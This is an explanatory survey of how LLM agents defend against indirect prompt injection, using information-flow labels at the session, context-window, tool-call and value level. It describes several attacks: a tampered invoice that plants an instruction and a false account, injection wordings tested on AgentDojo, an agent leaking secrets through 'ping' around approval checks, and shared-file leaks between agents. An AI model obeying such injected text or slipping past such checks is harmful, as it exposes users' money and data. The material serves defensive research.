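# How finely to track trust in long-running AI agent sessions: by session, context window, tool call or value

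## Agents, injected instructions and trust labels

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. If a user asks an agent to summarise the week's email and send the summary to a manager, the agent reads the mailbox, writes the summary and sends it, all with the user's permissions. Much of what it reads comes from other people. Anyone can send an email, publish a web page or issue an invoice, and an attacker can write one that makes the agent act against the user's interests.

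One family of defences uses information-flow control, an old idea from computer security. The defence labels data with who could have written it and who may see it, and passes the label on to whatever the agent makes from that data. Ordinary software checks the labels before anything consequential happens. The designer has to decide how much each label covers, from everything the agent has done since it started down to a single account number. A coarse label is simple and hard to get around, but it blocks most useful actions once the agent has read an email from a stranger. Finer labels let more of the work go ahead, but they need more machinery and create more places to make a mistake. The problem is worse for agents that run for days, because they read more untrusted text and carry it into more of their later work.

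### The agent loop

Most agents, from coding tools to personal assistants, share one control structure (Prakash, 2026, *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft paper that introduced a defence called FIDES, defines this structure formally. In plain words, the structure works as follows.

1. The software assembles the context window, which is the text the model reads in one call: the developer's instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and the results of earlier tool calls. Descriptions of the available tools go in too.
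2. The model reads all this and produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, meaning a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `read_emails(number=3)`.
3. If it is a tool call, the software runs the function, or refuses to.
4. The software appends the result to the conversation and goes back to step 1.

The loop ends when the model produces an answer. The model and the surrounding code that chooses the tools are together called the planner.

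The model only produces text, which has no outside effect until ordinary software acts on it. The natural place for a policy, a rule that allows or blocks a call, is therefore between steps 2 and 3. The simplest planner never removes anything from the history, so an email the agent fetched in its third step is still in the model's input at its fortieth, where it can influence the choice of tool.

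Forty steps is now a short run. Anthropic reported on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, written for the Chinese news site Huxiu, 余 (2026) describes a longer run in which Fable 5.2 started with an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days without a break, and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop.

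Other long-running agents spend most of their time waiting. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep until an event arrives, do one stretch of work, save what they need and go back to sleep, indefinitely. Prakash's running example is a stock-ordering agent that collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve a price, and then waits three weeks for the goods. Continuous work accumulates untrusted text in context windows, whereas an agent that sleeps and wakes passes it through storage. A defence for the second kind of agent must therefore preserve the trust label when the text is saved and reloaded.

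### Indirect prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone inserts instructions into a model's input to make the model depart from its task. The instructions can arrive directly in the prompt, or indirectly, in content the agent will fetch later, such as a web page, a file or an email. Indirect injection is the kind that matters here, because the attacker needs no access to the agent, which fetches the content itself and already has the user's permissions.

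A model cannot reliably reject such text because it receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Before each call, the software flattens the whole conversation into this sequence, including both the user's request and the stranger's email, with markers to show which is which. A database can accept a command and its parameters through separate channels, so that no parameter can ever become a command, but a language model has only one channel. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the security researcher Ariel Fogel as saying at a conference in June 2026 that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries inside the token sequence.

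Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in tool results, which lowers the success rate of injected instructions. But this is a learned tendency, and attackers can change their wording. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several wordings on GPT-4o, then a leading model. A bare order to ignore previous instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 5.4% of cases. Text presented as an important message from the user, asking for one small job before the main task, achieved it in 57.7%. These figures are too old to describe current models, but the gap between them shows that resistance to one wording is weak evidence of resistance to another.

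The wording of a sentence doesn't determine whether it is an instruction to the agent, so better reading comprehension would not solve the problem either. "Transfer the amount to this account" is harmless in a bill the user has asked the agent to pay, but it is an attack if the user asked only for a summary of the bill. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "attribution confusion" for an agent's failure to tell whose instruction it is following. They also acknowledge that a user may delegate deliberately, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe from a web page. A blanket rule against obeying fetched text would therefore block legitimate requests.

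Some attacks contain no instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious data injection as a separate route, in which the attacker supplies a false value and the agent uses it while doing what the user wanted. A false value may also affect only the agent's judgement. Qu and colleagues describe a submitted paper whose self-praise sways a reviewing agent towards a good score. Every tool call in that case is legitimate, so a check on tool calls would not detect the attack.

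### The invoice

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, describes a case that combines an injected instruction, a false value and a delay.

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a supplier, Acme, and keep the details for later. An attacker has tampered with the invoice, replacing the payment account with their own and adding a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. The agent stores the invoice, and nothing bad happens. On Tuesday the user writes, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

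The hidden instruction works only if the planner reads it. If the stored text enters the context window on Tuesday, the planner may choose a tool call that nobody asked for. The account number attack works even if the planner never sees the instruction or ignores it. The planner will still look up the account on the invoice and pay into it, using exactly the sequence of calls the user intended. A defence that stops the first attack can therefore miss the second.

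The delay matters because the user's request on Tuesday is genuine and mentions no web page, email or attachment. A defence that checks only Tuesday's messages finds nothing from a stranger until the agent opens its own memory.

### Five possible units of trust

A defence could hang its label on any of five things.

| Unit | What it is | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Everything an agent does between a start and a reset, possibly over several user requests | Monday and Tuesday together, if nobody resets the agent overnight |
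| Context window | The text the model reads in one call | Whatever the planner has in front of it when it decides to pay |
| Tool call | A request by the model, which software carries out, to run a named function with given arguments | The payment, with its account number and amount |
| Value | One piece of data | The account number alone |
| Memory item | A value that the agent stores so that later requests or sessions can use it | The invoice as saved on Monday |

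Anthropic uses "session" for the transcript of messages and tool calls from a single stretch of work, so an always-on agent goes through many sessions. In the table, however, a session ends only when a reset clears what the agent carries.

A session and a context window hold the same content in a short task, but they differ in a long one when the software drops or condenses old messages to make room, or when a main agent hands part of the job to subagents with their own windows. A tool call is an event, and its label summarizes the data that went into it. Memory items are also values, but they belong in a separate row because they outlast the context in which the agent created them, and many systems store the text without recording where it came from.

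A designer can track trust at more than one level. Costa and colleagues, for instance, keep one running label for the context and separate labels for individual values, and check both when the agent proposes a tool call.

### Labels, lattices and the join

A label records the data's integrity (whether an outsider could have written it) and its confidentiality (who may see it). These properties are independent. For example, a public web page is untrusted but not secret, while a payroll file is both trusted and secret. Both ideas predate language models by decades. Girrens and Wang trace confidentiality to the work of Bell and LaPadula and integrity to Biba.

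In the simplest scheme each half has two levels. Integrity is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and confidentiality is either L (low, public) or H (high, secret). Each pair has an order, which mathematicians write with the sign ⊑:

- T ⊑ U
- L ⊑ H

The order gives the direction in which data may move without harm. Trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable, and public data may go where secrets may go. The opposite moves are the dangerous ones. Putting the two halves together gives four labels, from (T, L), the least restrictive, to (U, H), the most. A set of labels with such an order, in which any two have a least upper bound, is what this literature calls a lattice. (Strictly it is a join-semilattice, since nothing here needs greatest lower bounds.)

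The least upper bound of two labels is their join, written ⊔. It is the label for data that comes from both sources:

- T ⊔ U = U
- L ⊔ H = H

Mixed data is as untrusted as its worst source and as secret as its most secret one. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a supplier's public price list with an internal budget and to draft a note. The price list carries the label (U, L), because the supplier wrote it and anyone may read it. The budget carries (T, H). The note gets

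(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H),

which is more restrictive than either source. Sending the note to the supplier could leak the budget, and placing an order on the strength of it could let the supplier's text steer the company's money. The agent may still show the note to the user. Proportions play no part in any of this. If one line of the price list went into ten pages about the budget, the label would be the same.

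Two levels are often too few, and Costa and colleagues also describe labels that are sets of people. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two such labels keeps only those who may read both sources. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one file and Ben, Chen and Dora may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a text that draws on both. The integrity label is the set of people who could have written the data, and the join of two such labels includes everyone in either set.

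Costa and colleagues give two basic policies that use these labels to decide which tool calls may proceed. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to make the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a call that sends information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy alone does not prevent an injection, since a hijacked agent can still act, but it limits what information the attacker can steal.

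### Taint tracking and soundness

As the agent works, labels have to pass from inputs to everything computed from them, which is called taint tracking. This is simple for an ordinary function. The result of a tool call gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read, and anything the tool writes gets the same label.

A model's replies are harder to label because nobody can tell which of the several thousand words in its context window shaped a given reply. Costa and colleagues therefore cautiously give each reply the join of the labels on everything in the window. One untrusted email in the window makes every later reply untrusted for as long as the email stays there. The next tool call inherits that label, and so does its result. This starts label creep, the spread of restrictive labels to data and actions that don't need them.

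Tracking is sound if it never labels data as more trusted or less secret than its sources justify. A sound tracker can still make mistakes, but only by being too cautious. A tracker that searches each outgoing message for passages copied from untrusted documents is unsound, even if it does well on average. It would miss a translated passage and treat the attacker's text as the agent's own.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that labels every item (U, H) is sound, but an agent restricted by those labels could never pay a bill. Achieving both soundness and precision is harder, and designs differ mostly in how much of one they give up for the other.

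A sound tracker also depends on the labels it starts from. If somebody marks a shared folder as trusted and outsiders can write to it, correct propagation spreads the wrong label. A tracker can also be sound for one kind of flow but not another. In an implicit flow, data influences what the agent does next without being copied. An onlooker who sees which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about a secret that appears in none of the calls. Costa and colleagues guarantee confidentiality only for explicit flows, because blocking implicit flows would come close to forbidding every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything confidential.

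The fraudulent invoice is labelled (U, H) because an outsider wrote it and the user would not want it published. A genuine invoice from Acme would get the same label, because a label records where data came from, not whether it is correct. A policy that requires a trusted account number will therefore block both the fraudulent payment and the honest one. A useful defence needs another way to let the honest payment through, such as an account number from the user's own records.

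### AgentDojo

Most measurements in this field come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs published in 2024. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and made-up data, and pairs ordinary user requests (user tasks) with an attacker's goals (injection tasks). The first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

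| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car hire) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A user task might be to pay the bill in a certain file, and an injection task might be to send as much money as possible to the attacker. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email or on a web page, and always where the agent has to read it to do its job. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 task pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It is still in regular use. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through all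 four settings.

Researchers who test label-based defences usually use the "tool knowledge" attack. It builds on the important-message wording and assumes that the attacker knows which tools the agent has, so the injected text can list the sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a strong attack, but its script is fixed, and an attacker who tailored the text to a particular defence could do better.

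Scoring is mechanical. Each task comes with a small program that inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account after the agent has finished, along with the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge, on the sensible ground that an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks;
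- utility under attack, the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal comes about.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model in the original tests, these were 78%, 51% and 34%. Command R+, a much weaker model, had an attack success rate of about 1%, mostly because it was too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks. It completed only a quarter of the user tasks. A defence can also get a low attack success rate by blocking everything, so the rate means little unless utility is reported with it.

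AgentDojo has no trust labels, so anyone testing a label-based defence on it has to add them. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task in the benchmark targets it. This allows a clean comparison, but it relies on knowing where the attacks are, and no deployed system has that information. They also checked by hand the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful, and found that a policy had blocked the tool call in some of them. Small non-zero attack success rates for strict defences are therefore worth checking.

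The benchmark has a larger gap for long-running agents. Its longest tasks take 18 tool calls, and each task starts from a fresh state. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves noted that if an agent handled several requests without a reset, an injected text could tell it to wait for a request that involves the tools the attack needs. AgentDojo cannot test for such an attack because the reset removes the injected text before the next request arrives.

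## One label for a whole session or context window

The coarsest way to track trust is to keep one label for everything the agent has read. Costa and colleagues define a basic planner with taint tracking that works this way, and FIDES improves on it. Between steps, the basic planner stores only the conversation history and one label for it.

### The basic planner with taint tracking

The planner handles each new message as follows.

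1. It appends the message to the history.
2. It replaces the history's label with the join of the old label and the message's label.
3. If the message came from the user or from a tool, the planner sends the whole history to the model. The model's reply gets the history's label.
4. If the message is the model's request for a tool call, the tool's name and every argument get the label of that request. The software checks the policy and either runs the call or aborts the run.
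5. If the message is the model's final answer, the planner passes it to the user with its label.

Step 2 does most of the work:

history label ← history label ⊔ message label

The developer wrote the tool descriptions, so they count as trusted and public and add nothing to the join.

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples of this effect, a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and send them to somebody as a Slack message.

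| Message | Its label | History label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| The model's request to read three emails | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| The emails | (U, H) | (U, H) |
| The model's request to send the Slack message | (U, H) | (U, H) |

A policy that allows consequential actions only in a trusted state blocks the last call. Even the recipient's name is now untrusted, because the model wrote it out again after reading the emails. The user typed the name originally, but the planner cannot distinguish this run from one in which an email supplied it. The block is unfortunate because the two correct calls are the same whatever the emails contain.

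The design is sound because the history's label is always at least as restrictive as the label of every message in it, and the model's reply can draw only on the history and the tool descriptions. The reply's label therefore covers every source that could have shaped it, including sources that affected only the choice of tool. This holds however the model behaves, even if it obeys every injected instruction.

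It covers only the calls the agent makes, though, so if an email persuades the agent to skip a payment, there is no call to check. Costa and colleagues also treat answers to the user as harmless by default, so a misleading summary gets through.

The planner can also miss a leak that happens within a single call, because it checks the call against the labels that exist before the call runs. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in one call. The history contains nothing confidential at the time of the check, so the call passes, and the label rises only after the tool has sent the ledger. The paper proposes checking the label that the call would produce, which requires somebody to declare in advance what each tool reads.

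The label can never become less restrictive, because a join is at least as restrictive as both of its inputs. Deleting the email doesn't help if the model has written anything since reading it, because those replies stay in the history and carry the untrusted label too. A summary that the model writes to save space also inherits the label. To regain a trusted label, the planner has to return to a copy of the history from before the email was read, or start with an empty window.

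Kravchenko and colleagues prove that such a label can tighten only finitely many times. With the four labels used so far, it can tighten at most twice. If the label lists ten permitted readers and has two levels of trust, it can tighten at most eleven times. They also prove that once a policy blocks a call because of low trust or a forbidden recipient, the agent cannot unblock it by reading further, even if it fetches better evidence from a perfectly trusted source.

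### Label creep

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, take the term "label creep" from a 2003 article by Sabelfeld and Myers on programming languages.

The spread of a label is creep only when it reaches data that shouldn't carry that label. In the Slack example, the emails should carry their label, and so should any summary of them, but the recipient's name shouldn't. *Sightline* (2026) makes creep measurable by counting only the labels that an output receives from inputs that didn't flow into it.

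Label creep is faster in an agent with one label than in most programs. A program that tracks taint usually has a label for every variable, so an untrusted string in one variable doesn't taint the others. When an agent has one label for its whole session or context window, a single untrusted string taints everything in it.

A single label works particularly badly for coding agents, because the untrusted text often contains the assignment. When a stranger reports a bug, the agent has to read the report before it can edit files or run tests. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) tested a lock with a single yes-or-no taint mark on 12 harmless workflows that began with such reports. It rejected 10 of them (83.3%). They built these workflows to test their own finer-grained system, which rejected none, so the figure is a poor estimate for coding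 agents in general. But any agent whose instructions arrive in text from outsiders will be marked as tainted at the first step.

### How long a context stays clean

A simple calculation shows why the length of a session matters so much. Suppose, as an illustration, that each step has a 5% chance of reading untrusted data, and that the steps are independent of each other. Nobody has measured the 5%. The probability that the context is still clean after n steps is

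P(clean after n steps) = 0.95ⁿ.

| Steps | Chance that the context is still clean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

On average, the agent completes 19 clean steps before its first untrusted read, however long the session goes on. That is about a fifth of a 100-step session and less than 2% of a 1,000-step one. The risk of an untrusted read would have to be at most 0.7% per step for an agent to have an even chance of staying clean for 100 steps, and at most 0.07% for 1,000 steps.

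This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, but in practice untrusted reads cluster. An agent that sorts email reads strangers' text at nearly every step, while one that tidies up a company's own code may never read any. In the extreme case, one session in twenty reads untrusted data at every step and the other nineteen never do. The average rate is still 5%, but 95% of sessions stay clean at any length. Long sessions of mixed work are closer to the formula, and specialised ones are closer to the extreme case. Designers can keep most sessions clean by gathering the untrusted reads into a few.

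### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most developers don't run a label tracker. They use rules of thumb that apply the same reasoning to a whole session, or to the whole set of tools an agent has. The best known comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities:

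- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

With all three, an injected instruction can make the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this. Willison doesn't accept a filter as a substitute, because the 95% catch rate that vendors advertise is a failing grade in web security. An attacker with 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one past such a filter.

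The combination is easy to create by accident. In Willison's example, a single GitHub connector supplied all three ingredients because it could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and open pull requests that outsiders can see. External communication includes any web request, even one to load an image, because the address can carry stolen data.

In terms of labels, the trifecta describes a session that can reach (U, H) and still has a channel to the outside. It covers only data theft, and the invoice attack, where the agent pays the right bill into the wrong account, doesn't require a leak.

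Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third capability. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without a fresh context window, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. The name comes from Chromium's *The Rule of Two*, a guideline for browser code that allows at most two of an unsafe programming language, untrustworthy input and no sandbox.

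Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

| Pair | Example | What the designer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses that it constructed itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that fills in forms and visits any site | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private information |
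| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's production systems | A filter on authorship keeps outsiders' text out of the context window |

Meta's original diagram labelled all three pairs "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to this label for the pair A and C, since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only systems that don't matter much, such as a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The rule holds under this reading of B, but the designer has to decide which systems are sensitive.

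Software can enforce such rules statically, based on what an agent could do, or dynamically, based on what it has done. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a static example in which an imaginary company lets no agent hold both permission to read the database and permission to send external email. If an agent would otherwise get both, the software removes the email permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a dynamic rule under which, once an agent reads confidential content, the software either blocks external sending for the rest of the session or refers the action to the user. The dynamic check lets more work through, because an agent that never opens a confidential file can still send email. But the user may discover only after an hour's work that the agent can no longer finish the task.

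### A session that changes its task

Both rules are easiest to apply to an agent with one job. Suppose instead that a user asks an agent in the morning to compare printers on the web and request quotes through the suppliers' forms. In the afternoon, in the same session, the user asks it to check the department's budget and order the chosen printer through the internal purchasing system.

Under Meta's rule, the morning's work needs A and C, and the afternoon's needs B and C. Each request would pass on its own, but the session as a whole has all three properties. This is dangerous because the text of the suppliers' pages is still in the window when the agent gets access to the purchasing system, and a hostile page could have included an instruction to wait until then. Meta therefore counts properties per session, not per request.

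Applying Willison's test to the agent's tools rules out the whole setup before the agent starts work. That is safe, but it also forbids the web research, which put no private data at risk. If the test is applied instead to what the agent has read, it permits the morning's work and becomes relevant when the agent opens the budget.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration in the middle of a session. In its example, an agent starts with A and C while using the internet, then makes a one-way switch to B, giving up communication when it accesses internal systems. In the printer example, the agent can therefore read the budget and recommend a purchase but can't place the order. The user has to approve the order or start a new session.

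A new session with B and C could place the order, but the agent needs to know which printer to buy. If it reads a note from the morning's session, the new session also contains untrustworthy input, even if the note is only a product name. The rule doesn't define how much text counts. The user could type the name instead, which is a small act of endorsement. A reset also achieves little if the agent reloads its old notes from unlabeled memory.

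If the tasks are reversed and the budget comes first, the agent can act on internal systems while its context is still trusted. The budget is then in the context window when the agent goes to the web, and any web request could leak the figures, so it has to browse under restrictions like those on the travel assistant. The label goes from (T, L) to (T, H) to (U, H), whereas in the original order it went from (T, L) to (U, L) to (U, H). Both sequences end at the same label, but the agent gets more done if it takes its consequential actions before its first untrusted read. This doesn't help with the printer, because the agent has to do the research before it can place the order.

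### Marking the whole context after one read

Two designs from 2026 each use a single mark for the whole context, one for integrity and the other for confidentiality. They differ in what happens after the mark appears.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) includes an integrity rule in its defence against injected text that spreads from agent to agent. The rule marks the model's whole state as contaminated after one exposed read of an untrusted source, meaning a read that puts the text itself into the model's context. Zha and Wang chose a rule this coarse because it is undecidable in general whether a text has influenced the model's later decisions.

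A contaminated agent may still summarise, classify, extract and analyse. It may also write ordinary output files, which the software marks as derived from tainted data. The software denies or asks for approval of a long list of high-risk actions, including running shell commands, sending messages to other agents or outside systems, and changing permissions, trusted memory or shared state. The agent regains its abilities only after a context reset or a decision by a mechanism outside the model, such as a deterministic check or a person's approval.

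This is less disruptive than aborting the run, as the basic planner does at the first forbidden call. It suits an agent that produces a report, but an agent that answers customers' emails would need approval for every reply, because reading the customer's message contaminates the agent. Zha and Wang report that legitimate workflows continued under the full defence, but give no completion rate.

FlowSeal, the confidentiality design in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), protects a person's records from people who talk to that person's agent. It gives private records a high label and outside destinations a low one. When the agent reads a record, the software joins the record's label into the context's label. From then on, the software holds every message or document edit that would reach an unapproved destination. Blacklisted recipients never receive anything.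 For other unapproved recipients, a separate model reads the private records involved and the proposed output, but none of the conversation, and replies "safe" or "blocked".

In one of their attacks, the attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about the victim and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries that remain are the true ones. A tracker that looks for copied text would miss this leak, but a label on the whole context makes the edits suspect simply because the agent made them after reading the records, so they go to the checker. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items under an earlier defence that relies on the model's own judgement, and none under FlowSeal.

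Across all of Shim and colleagues' tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of sensitive items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The loss is small even though the label covers the whole context, because the label decides only when to call the checker, and the checker lets most harmless messages through. The guarantee is weaker as a result, because it depends on the checker, which is a language model. Shim and colleagues prove that no private record reaches an outsider unless the checker makes a mistake. They also leave prompt injection out of their threat model, so the figures cover manipulative requests but not hidden instructions.

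### Contexts as compartments

The main remedy for label creep is to split work across contexts, each with its own label. A subagent can then read a dangerous web page without changing the main agent's label. Meta's advice to start a new session is a simple version of this, in which the contexts run one after the other. Agents that already hand work to subagents have the separate contexts this requires.

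If the subagent returns a free-text summary, the summary carries the subagent's label, and the main context takes on that label as soon as it reads the summary. Running the subagent in a separate context therefore helps only if the main agent doesn't need to read the result, or if the result is so restricted that the designer is willing to trust it.

*L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, gives an example of a restricted result. An agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write, without opening them itself. A small program fetches each report's page and passes it to a fresh subagent that has no files, network access or other permissions. The subagent judges whether the page reports a certain kind of fault, and the program converts its reply into one of three words fixed in advance. A hostile page that takes over the subagent completely can still affect only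 which word comes out, which is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence per call. The protection disappears if the main agent also fetches the page.

APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues, creates compartments on demand. When a read would tighten the main label, the agent can open a disposable branch that starts with a copy of the conversation so far. The branch reads the data, takes on the tighter label and returns an answer in a fixed form, while the main conversation and its label stay unchanged. The branch can still choose a false answer from the permitted ones, so whether to trust the answer is a separate decision. In 6,600 test episodes, APPA as a whole completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that tested its defences.

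Separate contexts must also be kept separate in practice, and shared files can undo that separation. Two coding agents may share a folder, where one can read passwords but has no network access, and the other has network access but can't read passwords. Each satisfies the Rule of Two. But if the first writes a password into a shared file and the second sends the file out, together they have leaked a password, which neither could do alone. Hegelich and colleagues make this a central argument against judging agents one at a time, and their system records where the contents of shared files came from. Compartments therefore need labels on whatever passes between them, including files.

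### How much the arrangement of agents can recover

Gregory and colleagues measured what better compartments can achieve on their own. They simulated groups of agents without using a language model. Each task is a random set of tool calls, some of which depend on the results of others, and the simulator distributes the calls among the agents. A chosen number of the calls introduce a high-sensitivity label. Any agent that receives labelled context, even just to pass it along, takes on the label and keeps it for the rest of the task, because the simulation has no mechanism for lowering labels.

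They measured utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one. For each task, they worked out an ideal network, in which two agents are linked only if one needs the other's results. A better arrangement could avoid any loss beyond the ideal network's. Most experiments used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each.

With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the avoidable loss was:

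- about 5 percentage points for a star, where all messages go through one orchestrator;
- about 4 points for a hierarchy with managers and a supervisor;
- about 3 points for a ring.

A full mesh, in which every agent can talk directly to every other, did as well as the ideal. Less connected networks lose utility because of routing. An orchestrator that relays one sensitive result keeps the high label and attaches it to everything it relays afterwards. Across nine network shapes, utility loss fell as the share of possible direct links rose (rank correlation −0.96). The avoidable loss also grew as tasks lengthened from 4 to 20 calls.

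Using one label for a whole context window is awkward for common designs in which a main agent directs subagents and reads their reports. The subagents' contexts may stay clean, but the main agent's context takes on the label of every report it reads, and the main agent usually makes the important decisions.

Two other changes reduced the loss. The first was going from 5 agents to 20, since each additional context isolates part of the work. But a full mesh of 5 agents has 10 links to monitor, and one of 20 has 190. A full mesh of the more than 1,000 subagents that built an operating system would have about half a million. Sparser random networks performed nearly as well as the full mesh with far fewer links. The second change was giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as having one banking agent handle all the financial data. This lowered the loss in every network tested, which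 fits the earlier point about gathering untrusted reads together.

These figures count labelled calls, not failed tasks. A policy would allow many labelled calls, such as searches and calculations, so the loss in completed work could be smaller. It could also be larger if the policy blocks a single call that the task depends on, such as the payment the user wanted. The simulated labels represent secrecy, but labels for untrusted data would spread through the same joins.

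Even the ideal network loses a good deal of utility. If 10 of a task's 20 calls introduce a high label, at least half the calls count as lost under any arrangement, even before the label spreads. The label then spreads along the links that the task needs, because an agent that has to act on a result must receive it along with its label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design can recover only part of the lost utility, and that recovering the rest requires a safe way to lower labels.

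## Checking each tool call on its own

A label on the whole context describes what the agent has read, so it blocks harmless and dangerous tool calls alike. A defence can instead check each call separately. Just before a call runs, ordinary software compares the tool's name and arguments with a policy and allows or blocks the call.

Security engineers call such a checkpoint a reference monitor. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), every request has to pass through the monitor, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and the policy should grant only the permissions the task needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that a tool call suits such a check because software can compare its name and typed arguments with a rule.

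The software can look at the call alone, or it can also use the labels on the call and its arguments.

### Checks that ignore history

The simplest restriction is to remove tools. Before the agent starts, a model selects the tools the user's request needs, and the software removes the others. An agent that only has to summarise emails can't send money, even if an email contains instructions to do so. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, this tool filter reduced successful AgentDojo attacks from 152 to 20.

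The filter ignores arguments, so an agent allowed to email the user's manager can also email an attacker. The filter also has to choose the tools before the agent has read anything. If the user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email, you can't tell from the request which tools those jobs need.

An allow-list names calls that may run without further checks. It fails if a permitted call can do more than the list's author realised. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case involving Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. An injected instruction got the agent to leak secrets with `ping`. This worked because looking up the other computer's address also sends a message to the outside.

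Rules that check a call's arguments are more precise. They can allow `send_email` only to addresses at the user's company, or `send_money` only for amounts under $100.

In long sessions, these checks have the advantage of carrying nothing over from one call to the next, so no label can spread, and a fixed policy doesn't restrict the agent more as the session goes on. But they can't distinguish a call the user wanted from an identical call prompted by a stranger's email.

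### How Progent writes and updates its rules

Progent is a system for writing such conditions and changing them during a task. A policy is a list of rules, each with this form:

effect, tool, *when* {conditions on the arguments}, *fallback* action

A rule's effect is "allow" or "forbid". Its conditions can compare numbers, check whether a list contains an item, measure a list's length or match a text pattern. A rule can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". When the agent proposes a call, the software does the following.

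1. It collects the rules for that tool and puts the "forbid" rules first.
2. It goes through them until it finds one whose conditions the arguments meet. That rule decides.
3. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

The fallback determines what happens after a block. The software can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. Shi and colleagues use the error message by default.

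Few users would write such rules for every request, so a language model writes them. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in a particular email. The email turns out to contain a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account.

| Moment | What the policy allows | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Searching for that one email | First policy |
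| The agent has read the email | Also reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages | Expansion, which needs approval |
| The agent has looked up the name | The same calls, but Slack messages only to `alice` | Narrowing, which is automatic |
| The agent has read a message with an injected request to forward the inbox | The same as before | None, if the approver refuses any expansion |

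If the agent follows the injected request and calls `send_email`, the software blocks the call because no rule matches it. The agent can still post the summary.

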